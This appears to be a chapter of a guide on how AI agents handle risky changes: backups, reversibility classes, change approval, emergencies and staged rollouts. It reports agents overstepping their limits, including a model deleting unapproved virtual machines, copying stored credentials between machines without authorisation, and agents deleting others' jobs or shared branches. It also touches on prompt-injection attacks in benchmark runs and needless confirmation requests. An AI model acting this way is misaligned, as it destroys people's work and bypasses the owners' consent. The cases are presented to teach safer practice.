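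Before deleting anything, the agent saves the accounts and everything that will disappear with them. The copy has to be somewhere the deletion command cannot reach, and preferably somewhere the agent's credential cannot delete from. The lost Git repository was inside the project the agent was damaging, and Crane had relied on backups that shared a volume with the original data.

A copy is useful only if it can be restored. Course slides from the University of Washington's *Data Integrity*, which draw on Google's handbook, recommend making a backup just before a risky update and add that restores are what people care about. The agent can load its copy into a scratch database and compare the rows with the originals. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging such a test by data integrity, the time allowed for recovery and the amount of recent data the organisation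 can tolerate losing. Data integrity alone was not enough for PocketOS, whose three-month-old backup restored quickly but lacked the recent bookings, and whose complete copy arrived after the weekend.

Finally, the agent acts on the narrowest target that will do the job. It deletes one account by number, checks the result, and continues with the rest of the list. It also prefers the narrowest kind of action, such as correcting a faulty setting. The Kiro agent at AWS instead deleted the environment and built a new one.

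Most of this takes a few seconds for a one-line edit to a file in Git, since the agent only has to confirm that Git holds the current version. A full copy of a table of many terabytes may be impractical, in which case the agent should treat a change to the table as irreversible and leave the decision to someone with authority over it.

Undoing a change is also a change and needs the same care. For example, restoring an earlier release can bring back security holes that the newer one had closed (Joyner, McCune and colleagues, *Design for Recovery*).

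### What restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party making the change must already be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because neither Crane nor the agent could write the data back, although a copy existed. A mistaken public post fails the third, because deleting the post does not make its readers forget it.

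Their experiments show that restoring even a perfect saved copy can cause damage. In one set, an agent edited a text file, another writer changed the same file, and the researchers then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. They used four versions of the file, with different characters and line endings.

Restoring the whole saved file worked in all four versions when nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. When the other writer had changed a separate paragraph, restoring the file erased that person's work every time. A more cautious method restored the file only if nothing had changed since the agent's edit, so it kept the later work but also left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's paragraph in all four versions. When both edits fell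 on the same line, the merge also left the file unchanged, which is reasonable because a program cannot determine which words the second writer would want to keep.

Git and the database program SQLite gave similar results. In one test, the agent made a Git commit (a saved set of changes) and a colleague made another on top of it. The usual undo command then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In another test, the agent created a database table, someone added a row, and dropping the table destroyed the row. The database was then back in its original state, so a check against that state would have passed.

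When other people are using a system, the agent should undo only its own change rather than return the whole system to its earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi did this in SQLite with a conditional command that restored the old value only if the row still held the value the agent had written. If someone else had changed the row in the meantime, the command matched no rows and the newer value remained. An agent can write this kind of undo for many simple updates if it saves both the old and new values.

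These small tests used artificial files and two to four variants of each situation, and the later edits always came before the undo started, never during it. The tests show that restoring a whole copy can destroy later work, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi also propose a common scale for the actions of agents. The example tools below come from their Git and SQLite tests.

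| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on outside state | Viewing staged changes in Git | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating an SQLite table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Resetting Git's staging area | Ask each time |
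| R4 | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Running an arbitrary write query in SQLite | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action's class depends on its worst applicable effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The details of a call can lower its class, and so can capturing the prior state, if the system confirms the capture before the call. A private file edit can become R1 in this way, but disclosure cannot, because a backup does not make information secret again.

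The accompanying registry labels 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Of these, 333 are in R0, 115 are in R4, and only 88 are in the three classes between them.

MCP tools can already carry hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes and compared the results with the registry's labels for the 481 tools where they could. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints gave a more cautious class for 85 of these and a less cautious one for 33. Some disagreement was unavoidable because no combination of hints translates into R2. But ten tools that the registry labels irreversible had hints that translated to R0 (no effect).

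The labels are not reliable enough to conclude that a quarter of the hints are wrong. AI systems helped to draft and audit the registry. The only human review covered 150 tools and was done by Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, who mostly approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry. There were no independent raters, so nobody knows how closely two careful people would agree.

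The review casts most doubt on R1, the class that matters most for letting an agent act alone. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry labels R1, but the reviewer put only two tools from the whole sample in that class. The gap comes partly from different assumptions about whether outsiders might notice a change. In their own tests, Waghmare and Sufi also found an exception to the R1 label for Git commits. If a merge is under way, the documented undo restores the files but loses Git's record of the merge.

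A class attached to a tool's name will always miss some differences in whether the tool's actions can be undone. For example, closing and reopening a browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi applied a gate using the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of two public benchmarks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Some runs contained prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker had planted in material the agent would read. The researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. Their gate would have stopped for approval before that action in all 29, while a simple rule that requires approval before every write would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web requests as possible data leaks,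 so they provide little evidence about reversibility itself.

The classes also did not reduce the number of requests. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have triggered 1,904 requests and the simple rule 1,895. Adding prior-state capture removed only one request, because almost none of the harmless actions were file edits that qualified. An agent that mainly edits code might benefit more. The replay also continued past each request without pausing, so it cannot show whether a pause would have prevented harm.

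### Searching for an undo before acting

Before an agent takes an action, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a way to undo that particular action, whereas Waghmare and Sufi look up a declared class. A person first writes down how each tool's effects relate to those of other tools. One tool may reverse another exactly, reverse it under certain conditions, or compensate for it with some loss. A tool may also use something up or send something outside the system, and *POLAR* treats both as irreversible.

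When the agent proposes an action, POLAR checks the current state of the database and works backwards to build a sequence of undo steps. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the rule, and a compensating step scores w × (1 − loss). An irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence scores as low as its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over every step u in the undo sequence π.

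In the version that Kang and colleagues tested, POLAR refuses an action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score falls below 0.80. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule writer is 0.95 confident that a cancellation undoes a booking. If the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the booking goes ahead. If it counts as a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76 and POLAR refuses. Taking the minimum makes sense because a single step that nobody can perform makes the whole sequence fail, however easy the other steps are.

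Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It raised the average task score in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and business. It helped most in the airline test, where four models gained 0.11 to 0.18, but the two strongest models scored lower. In the shop test, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

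The losses are unsurprising because customers often want actions that nobody can fully undo, and an agent that refuses will fail the task even when the customer asked for that action. POLAR's score measures whether the listed rules allow recovery, not whether the user authorised the action. The gains are hard to interpret because a weak agent may improve just by making fewer changes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not separate the effect of the search from that of general caution, and that task scores do not directly measure prevented harm.

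Neither POLAR nor Waghmare and Sufi's classifier carries out an undo. POLAR's sequence is a hypothesis about recovery, and the classifier relies on someone else to make the backup and write the restore procedure. Both can be wrong if the person who described the tools missed an effect, such as a command emptying its shadow database.

An agent with command-line access can prepare to undo a change without installing extra tools. Before making the change, it can write down the exact command that would undo it, name the saved data that command needs, and test the command on a scratch copy. If the agent cannot write the command, the change may be irreversible, and there is still time to choose another one.

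## Change approval: when an agent should ask, and what the answer covers

An agent that has checked its target and written down how to undo a change may still need someone's consent to make the change. It can't ask about every command, though, because a single task may involve hundreds. Organisations had the same problem with human engineers and dealt with it by sorting changes into classes that need different amounts of attention.

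### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL, the handbook of IT service management, has three classes of change.

A standard change is a low-risk change authorised in advance, on condition that whoever makes it follows a written procedure. Adding a fixed amount of disk space to a server might qualify. ServiceNow's *Change types*, the documentation for a commercial change-management product, adds that a standard change is frequent, has repeatable steps and has a proven history of success, so pre-approval depends on that record.

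A normal change needs assessment and authorisation before it happens. *Change Enablement*, Metro State University's guide to its own process, scales the assessment to the risk. A designated "change authority" gives consent. A change advisory board (CAB), a group that reviews proposed changes, may advise on high-impact changes, but ITIL 4 encourages organisations to rely on colleagues or automated tests where they can.

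An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, usually to end a serious outage, and follows a shortened procedure.

The US tax authority's *Change Management Policy* (IRS, 2026), revised along these lines in June 2026, requires staff to record a normal change as a request before anyone evaluates it, much as engineers at ING do with their tickets. The request identifies the affected systems and their dependencies, and includes an assessment of the operational, technical, security and business impacts. After making the change, staff add what they did and whether it worked. No individual may control a request from start to finish, so someone independent of the person doing the work must authorise it.

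### Boards and peer review

Most of the evidence on who should approve changes comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who work in software. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), almost 1,000 people described how their organisations handle changes. DORA sorted respondents into four performance groups by how often they deployed, how long finished code took to go live, how quickly they recovered from incidents and what share of their changes failed.

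Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if an outside approver, such as a change advisory board (CAB) or a senior manager, had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who had a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval boards than it looks, because waiting for a board lengthens the time code takes to go live, and that time is one of the four measures that define a low performer. The finding about failed changes is more informative, but it comes from a survey taken at one point in time, so cause and effect are hard to separate. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. If so, a board could prevent some failures and still look useless in the data, because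 the company started with more failures than its peers.

The respondents also reported their own failure rates. DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal referrals, and accepts that the sample probably leans towards organisations already familiar with its methods. At one point the report says earlier research found formal approval "negatively correlated" with failure rates. Read literally, that would favour the boards, because it links formal approval to fewer failures, but the report's next paragraph contradicts it, so it is probably a slip.

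DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends replacing outside boards with peer review during development, supported by automated tests, because people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. That is plausible, but neither of the two figures compares peer review with board approval, and the 1.8 figure is about whether people understand the process.

The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, analysed over a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019 and reported the results in *Implementing technology change*. The firms' change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected nothing all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, against 1.6% of all changes. Major changes are harder, so their higher incident rate does not show that reviewing them was pointless, and the high approval rate may partly mean that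 teams only submit work they have prepared well. Still, a board that never rejects anything probably isn't stopping many bad changes.

The FCA agrees with DORA that smaller and more frequent releases go better. It is less keen on peer review, which it lists with manual testing as prone to human error. It also found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer. The case for small changes seems fairly strong, and stronger than the case for any particular kind of approver. This suggests that an agent should ask the person closest to the system who has authority over it, and keep the change small enough for that person to understand.

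### Recognising the class and writing the request

An agent should treat a change as standard only if the organisation has already listed it. Suppose a team's instructions let an agent restart a web server whenever its memory use passes 90%. Restarting the web server at 93% is a standard change, but restarting the database server for the same reason is not, even if the agent is confident it would be safe. Confidence may justify a short assessment, but the change still needs someone's consent.

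Allow rules in coding tools, which let a user permanently permit a kind of command, are roughly equivalent to standard changes but often far broader. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by June 2026, and many of the rules let the agent run any Python or Node program. Because a rule like this specifies only a tool and not a procedure, it lets the agent do almost anything.

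Circumstances also change after someone writes a rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of standing rules written by people who don't work in software, cites earlier research finding that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. A user might let an agent delete everything in a folder of temporary files, and a colleague might later start keeping results there. The rule would still allow the deletion, so the agent has to notice that the folder no longer holds only the temporary files the user had in mind.

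Many small organisations have no list of standard changes, so a request to an agent authorises the ordinary steps needed to carry it out. Someone who asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake on a web page has already agreed to an edit of that page and gains nothing from being asked again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the testing of a family of models, treats needless requests for confirmation as a form of task avoidance. One of its tests checks whether agents ask permission when the task is already clear and no policy requires a pause.

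When a change does need consent, the request should state the target, the effect, the risk and the way back. Suppose someone has asked an agent to free up space on a database server, and the agent has found a large table that looks unused. It could write:

"May I drop one table, orders_2019_copy (41 GB), from the production database shop-main tonight? Nothing has read the table in the 90 days of logs I can see, but a yearly report might still use it. I have exported it to the backup store and loaded the export into a scratch database, which took 40 minutes."

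The owner can answer this prompt in a few seconds, and she may be the only person who knows about the yearly report. However, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents get approval, found that most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. Here that would be "DROP TABLE orders_2019_copy", which leaves out the possible report, the copy and the time needed to restore it.

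An agent should also collect its questions and ask once. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting a task, rather than only asking about individual actions. Some products let the user approve a plan instead of each step. The user then sees the whole change and how its parts fit together, and the agent can carry out the approved steps without interrupting her. If she doesn't answer, the agent doesn't have her consent and should work on something else.

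Models are already fairly good at asking when a policy requires it. In OpenAI's tests of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes messages and 0.93 on other confirmations. OpenAI includes a confirmation policy in the model's instructions at deployment, so these scores probably measure how well the model follows a stated policy. They don't show whether it would recognise an unlisted change that needed consent.

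### What the answer covers

Obtaining consent is not enough, because an agent can get a clear yes and then do something else. OpenAI's system card describes a case from internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol at the company. A user had authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software on a larger server), which the card calls 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find those names in one namespace (a grouping in which each name refers to one thing), so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking.

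The agent killed processes running on the substitute machines and forcibly removed Git worktrees, which are working copies of a project's files. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 may have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected. This account is a summary by OpenAI's automated monitor and lacks the user's exact words and the agent's full record, but the main facts are enough to judge what the user had agreed to.

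The user had approved deleting three named machines. The failed search gave the agent new information, but none of it pointed to machines 5, 6 and 7. The named machines might have been in another namespace, or a colleague might have deleted them already. The user might have mistyped the names, or the agent might have logged into the wrong account. In most of these cases deleting other machines would be wrong, and the agent could have investigated all of them without changing anything.

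A user's purpose can only help the agent decide what to propose. This applies here even though the user may have wanted to free up three machines, and the agent served that purpose. The agent could have reported that the three names did not exist in that namespace, listed the machines that did, and asked whether the user had meant any of them. The running processes were a further reason to ask, since they suggested that someone was using the machines.

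OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, where the model assumes an action is allowed unless explicitly prohibited. The card reports that serious cases were rare, though more frequent than with the previous model. Under change approval, an action needs permission even if nobody has prohibited it. The user had not prohibited deleting machine 6, and no reasonable user would think to list every machine that should be kept.

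An agent can't read an approval completely literally either, or it would have to ask before every keystroke. A workable test is to compare the change it is about to make with the one the person approved, looking at the target, the effect, the risk and how the change can be undone. If any of these has become materially worse or different, the agent needs new approval. Suppose a user has approved deleting machines A, B and C tonight, with a copy of each saved first.

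| What the agent finds | What the consent covers |
|---|---|
| Machine A has to shut down before deletion | Shutting it down, because deletion includes that step |
| Machine B does not exist | Nothing in B's place; the agent reports that B is missing |
| The copy of machine C fails | No deletion of C, because the way back has gone |
| Someone started a job on machine A an hour ago | No deletion of A yet, because the risk is higher than the user knew |
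| Machine D looks just like A and seems unused | Nothing; D needs a request of its own |

Vague instructions need more care because they give the agent no exact name to match. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples from the company's incident log. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in Git). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern it had written, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. In both cases the agent could have shown the user a list before deleting anything.

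Even a program built to check consent can misjudge what an approval covers. Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to judge an agent's actions, and in an early test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it let 17% through. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the checker had usually identified the danger but had accepted an earlier remark as consent when it did not cover the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the checker took this to permit a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. Approving one deletion doesn't mean agreeing to the next, and an agent should not treat a series of yeses as standing permission unless the user says it is.

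### When a question is worth its cost

Some changes fall within an agent's authority but might still benefit from a second opinion. A simple calculation helps the agent decide whether to ask. Let p be the chance that the change is wrong, q the chance that the approver catches the error if there is one, L the loss from a wrong change, and c the loss from asking.

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, it pays c, and the loss still happens when the change is wrong and the approver misses it, so the expected total is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Asking is cheaper when

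p × q × L > c.

Suppose p is 0.5%, q is 0.8 and c is $5, roughly the cost of a few minutes of an engineer's time. For a change that could cause a loss of $20,000, asking avoids an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $80, well above $5, so the agent should ask. For a change that could cause a loss of $50, asking avoids an expected loss of only $0.20, so the agent should proceed.

By the same calculation, an agent should group its questions. If it has a hundred similar $50 changes to make, a hundred separate requests cost $500 and avoid an expected loss of $20. One request for all of them costs about $5 and avoids the same loss, provided that the approver reads it as carefully. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile once a group contains at least 26 changes.

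All of the inputs are hard to know. An agent that has misunderstood the system will set p too low, so it is better to start from a measured rate and raise it if anything looks odd. The FCA's figures of 1.6% for all changes and 3.8% for major ones could be used as starting rates, although they come from firms with approval processes and may be too low for changes that nobody has reviewed. At 3.8%, asking about the $20,000 change avoids $608.

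L depends heavily on whether the agent can reverse the change. An agent that has saved and tested a copy can often turn a $20,000 loss into a $50 one, so it doesn't need to ask. The cost c should include the delay and the work lost when an approver refuses a change that was fine. Some losses, such as an injured patient, don't convert sensibly into dollars, so the agent should ask before risking them.

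The rule doesn't authorise an agent to act, so an agent that needs consent has to get it whatever the result of the calculation. For machines 5, 6 and 7, the calculation would also have favoured asking. There was a high chance that the agent had picked the wrong machines, and the user knew which ones she had meant, so she would almost certainly have noticed the mistake if asked.

### Why approvers catch less as requests multiply

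Setting q at 0.8 assumes that somebody reads the request. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier article. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands were harmless. Measuring q requires showing people a bad command and counting how many stop it.

For an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

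The result comes from a company explaining why it was about to replace manual prompts with an automatic check, and the testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. People may well look harder when their own data is at risk. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and q is unlikely to be anywhere near 0.8 for someone who has already clicked through fifty prompts.

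The drop greatly affects the asking rule. The table shows the smallest loss at which asking is worth its cost, with p fixed at 0.5% and c at $5.

| Approver | q | Smallest loss worth asking about |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive approver, as assumed above | 0.8 | $1,250 |
| Testers early in a session | 0.17 | about $5,900 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | $20,000 |

For a tired approver, asking about the $20,000 change only breaks even.

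Learning is probably part of the explanation. If one change in two hundred is wrong, a person who approves everything will be right 199 times on average before she approves a bad change, and each time she learns that she didn't need to read it. Time pressure adds to this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust.

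Some people eventually switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. These add up to more than 105, so some reports must involve both. One prompt showed only the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

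An unnecessary question therefore costs $5 to answer and also makes the approver a little less likely to catch the next serious error. The agent should count this added risk as part of c. The risk is also the best argument against asking about everything to be safe.

The rule only compares asking with acting at once, so it doesn't establish that an agent should go ahead with a risky change when its approver has stopped paying attention. The agent usually has other options. It can reduce L by saving a copy or choosing a narrower target. It can also try to raise q by writing a clearer request and sending it before the approver has answered fifty others.

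Some indirect evidence indicates that the form of the request matters. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that people read the plans, but 39% isn't the rate at which they catch errors, because they also reject plans for other reasons, such as disliking a design. How much a well-written request would raise q for dangerous changes is still unknown, but would be fairly easy to test.

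### Emergencies

Sometimes waiting for an answer does more harm than the change could. Suppose a shop's checkout starts failing just after a new feature goes live, and the shop loses $400 a minute. The agent could switch the feature off at once, but the engineer on call takes 15 minutes to respond, so waiting for her costs $6,000. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that switching it off is a mistake, that the mistake would cost $10,000, and that the engineer would have a 50% chance of catching it. Asking first then saves an expected $250, much less than the wait costs. The agent should act without waiting, provided that somebody has authorised this kind of action in advance.

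If the engineer instead replies within 30 seconds, the agent should ask, because waiting costs $200 and the question another $5, which is less than $250. DORA recommends making the regular approval process fast and reliable enough to use for emergencies too, which would leave fewer occasions for acting without an answer.

Organisations relax their rules in an emergency but don't abandon them. The IRS allows emergency changes only for incidents at its two highest priority levels or to prevent a significant disruption of service. Staff may limit their assessment to what time allows and record the change as soon as practicable. The change must still be authorised, through a faster process, and reviewed afterwards.

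For an agent, the authorisation can come from an emergency procedure that people have agreed beforehand. The procedure might state that if more than 20% of checkouts fail for five minutes, the agent may switch off any feature released in the past day, but only once, and must page the on-call engineer at the same time. This sets a trigger that the agent can't adjust, a short list of permitted actions and a limit on repeating them. The permitted actions should stop the damage and be easy to reverse. For example, the agent could be allowed to pause a faulty job but not to delete its data, because someone may need the data to repair the damage.

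The agent should also write down what it saw, what it did and how to undo it, so that people can review the decision. They may have few other records, since only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did.

An agent should not declare an emergency to gain these powers. Labelling a change an emergency removes most of the checks on it, so whoever wants the change has a reason to use the label. People probably misuse the label for this reason too. Emergencies made up 3–5% of the changes in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA links high shares to old infrastructure, which breaks more often, so loose labelling is at most part of the explanation.

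Agents also have their own problem here, because they work towards finishing a task and anything that blocks it can look urgent. In another case from OpenAI's system card, a user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running. When a job on a remote machine could not read its files, the agent searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to that machine and restarted the job. Nobody had authorised it to move credentials between machines. The stalled job was an inconvenience that the user could have dealt with in the morning.

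An agent that has misread the situation may also overestimate the harm of waiting, and its calculation will then favour acting because of that error. An outside trigger, such as an alarm with a fixed threshold or a person who declares the incident, doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the situation.

The hardest case is a real emergency when there is no written procedure and nobody answers. An agent can always stop its own work, and if its own change is causing the damage, it can undo that change by the method the owner approved. It can also keep trying to reach people and prepare a fix for them to apply. Beyond that, it should probably leave the system alone, even though a human engineer in the same position might shut the system down and be thanked for it. This will sometimes allow damage that a sensible action would have prevented. I think that risk is acceptable while nobody knows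 how often agents mistake an obstacle for an emergency. An organisation that disagrees can write the missing procedure.

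## Staged rollouts and canaries

An owner can approve a change with a mistake that neither she nor the agent has noticed, and a saved copy helps only after somebody notices it. A staged rollout helps people catch the mistake early, while it can do little damage.

A canary is the small part of a system that receives a change first. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame them before it overcame people. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's workbook for engineers who run large services, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation of it. The rest of the system is the control group, and engineers compare the canary with it during the observation period after each stage.

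A control group is necessary because systems vary for reasons unrelated to the change. If an engineer updates every server on Monday morning and compares Monday with Sunday, she can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of people returning to work. If she runs a canary and a control side by side, the return to work affects both, so she can estimate the effect of the update by comparing them.

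She also has to measure the two groups separately. In Google's example, a faulty version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests, so it adds only one percentage point to the whole service's error rate (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). That small increase is good for users but easy to miss on a chart. SRE Weekly's *Issue #496* summarises a related objection from the engineer Lorin Hochstein, that a slow rollout can obscure a problem or make it harder to detect. Measuring the groups separately answers much of this objection, but it doesn't work when the canary damages something both groups share, such as a database, because both then get worse together. Google therefore also recommends checking against absolute targets.

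### Tests, dry runs and backups

A test runs a change on chosen inputs before real users depend on it. Google's *Testing for Reliability* treats a passing test as evidence that specific behaviour has stayed the same, but that evidence doesn't cover behaviour nobody thought to test. Artificial traffic helps but tends to miss the odd states a real system gets into over time. It can also be dangerous, since artificial orders sent to a billing system might charge real credit cards.

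A dry run carries out every step of a job except writing its changes. *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* (Coucke, Sodt and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google uses dry runs for batch jobs, which are programs that process a large set of data and then stop. A dry run of a deletion lists the rows the job would delete. It can cover all the data at no risk, but it can't show how other programs react to the change, because they never receive it.

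A backup or other record of the prior state makes it possible to undo a change, but doesn't show whether the change will need to be undone. A canary helps show this by exposing a few real users or records to the change, so it can do real harm.

How much harm canaries prevent overall is uncertain. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. One of Waze's engineers wrote the article with an architect at Google Cloud, and Google helped build the deployment tool that Waze uses.

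### How AWS spaces its stages

Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), described the company's deployment system in an article that AWS (2021) submitted to the American standards agency NIST. Each production stage first deploys the new version to "one box", a single machine or its equivalent, which usually serves at most 10% of the requests in its area. If the box performs badly, the system automatically restores the old version. The box has its own alarms because its errors might be too few to trigger the service-wide alarm.

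The first full region to receive a change gets few requests, which limits the damage if the change is faulty. The second is a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code. After that, a typical pipeline updates three regions in parallel, then up to twelve, then the rest.

Observation periods get shorter as confidence increases. A typical AWS pipeline waits at least an hour after each one-box stage, at least 12 hours after the first region, and at least two to four hours after each later group. A change takes four or five business days to reach every region. Teams also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to the function that changed, because an hour in which nobody uses the new feature provides no evidence about it.

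### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal at 05:27. In those 78 minutes the file crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it.

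According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), each of the file's rules for recognising suspicious behaviour could refer to 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had a "match anything" wildcard in the 21st position, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. One of the new rules required that value, so the sensor read past the end of its input list in memory, and Windows crashed.

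CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, but its 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard, as did the rules it had released successfully in March and April. The validation program checked new files as if the sensor would supply all 21 inputs. CrowdStrike says it released the file because of the March tests, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. An agent could easily reason the same way after four safe edits to a settings file, even if the fifth edit used an option the others had left alone.

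CrowdStrike already staged its sensor software, releasing it first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration files bypassed these stages because CrowdStrike used them to respond quickly to new attacks. Speed was a reasonable goal, since a late rule leaves customers exposed, but a brief canary would almost certainly have caught this fault. The sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of a certain kind of communication between programs, so a handful of Windows machines would soon have gone down. The canary would have had to include Windows machines because the file did not harm Macs or Linux computers. CrowdStrike has since added a canary, followed by successively wider groups of machines, with an observation period after each stage.

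### How large a sample has to be

CrowdStrike's fault affected nearly every Windows machine that received the file, so a tiny sample would have been enough. Rarer faults need larger samples. Suppose a fault affects a fraction f of the items and an agent changes n of them at random. Each item escapes the fault with probability 1 − f, and all n escape with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one affected item is therefore

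1 − (1 − f)^n,

and the expected number of damaged items in the sample is f × n.

| Share of items affected (f) | Sample size (n) | Chance that the sample contains the fault | Expected damaged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 3 |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 1 |
| 10% | 30 | 96% | 3 |

In both rows near 95%, the expected damage is three items. This generally holds when f is small, because a 95% chance of finding a fault requires a sample of about 3/f items, and the fault damages about three of them. For a fault that affects one item in a thousand, the sample is about 3,000 items.

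The first stage should therefore be very small, since a few items are enough to reveal a fault that breaks almost everything. Later stages have to be larger to reveal rarer faults, and the formula also gives a rough guide to how fast they can grow. If n random items show no fault, any fault that affected more than about 3/n of the items would probably have appeared. If the next stage is k times as large, a fault rare enough to have been missed would damage at most about (3/n) × kn = 3k items. Growing tenfold puts about 30 items at risk, whatever the size of the previous stage, while going from 10 items to 10,000 puts about 3,000 at risk. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines* suggests starting with one or two accounts and then moving to about 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the data, which roughly follows this pattern.

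In AWS's minimum of 100 requests, a fault that affects 3% of requests would appear at least once about 95% of the time, but a 1% fault would appear only 63% of the time. The pipeline also waits for hours, during which a busy service will handle far more than 100 requests.

All these figures assume that the check detects every affected item it examines. If it detects each one with probability v, the chance of detecting the fault falls to 1 − (1 − fv)^n. With f at 1%, n at 300 and v at 10%, that chance is about 26% instead of 95%, and the change still damages three items in the sample on average. If the agent checks only that the database accepted each write, v is zero for any fault in the written values, and the check would miss the fault even if the agent changed every record.

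### Changing 10,000 records

Suppose a British retailer asks an agent to rewrite 10,000 customers' phone numbers in international form, so that 07700 900123 becomes +44 7700 900123. Another program uses the numbers to send delivery texts.

The agent first writes down its success criteria. Each new number must be valid for the country in the customer's address and keep the old digits after the prefix. The texting program must accept the new number, and no other field may change. The agent also records how many numbers it expects to change. Coucke and colleagues found that exact counts are sometimes too noisy when the data keeps changing, and they suggest using a range in that case.

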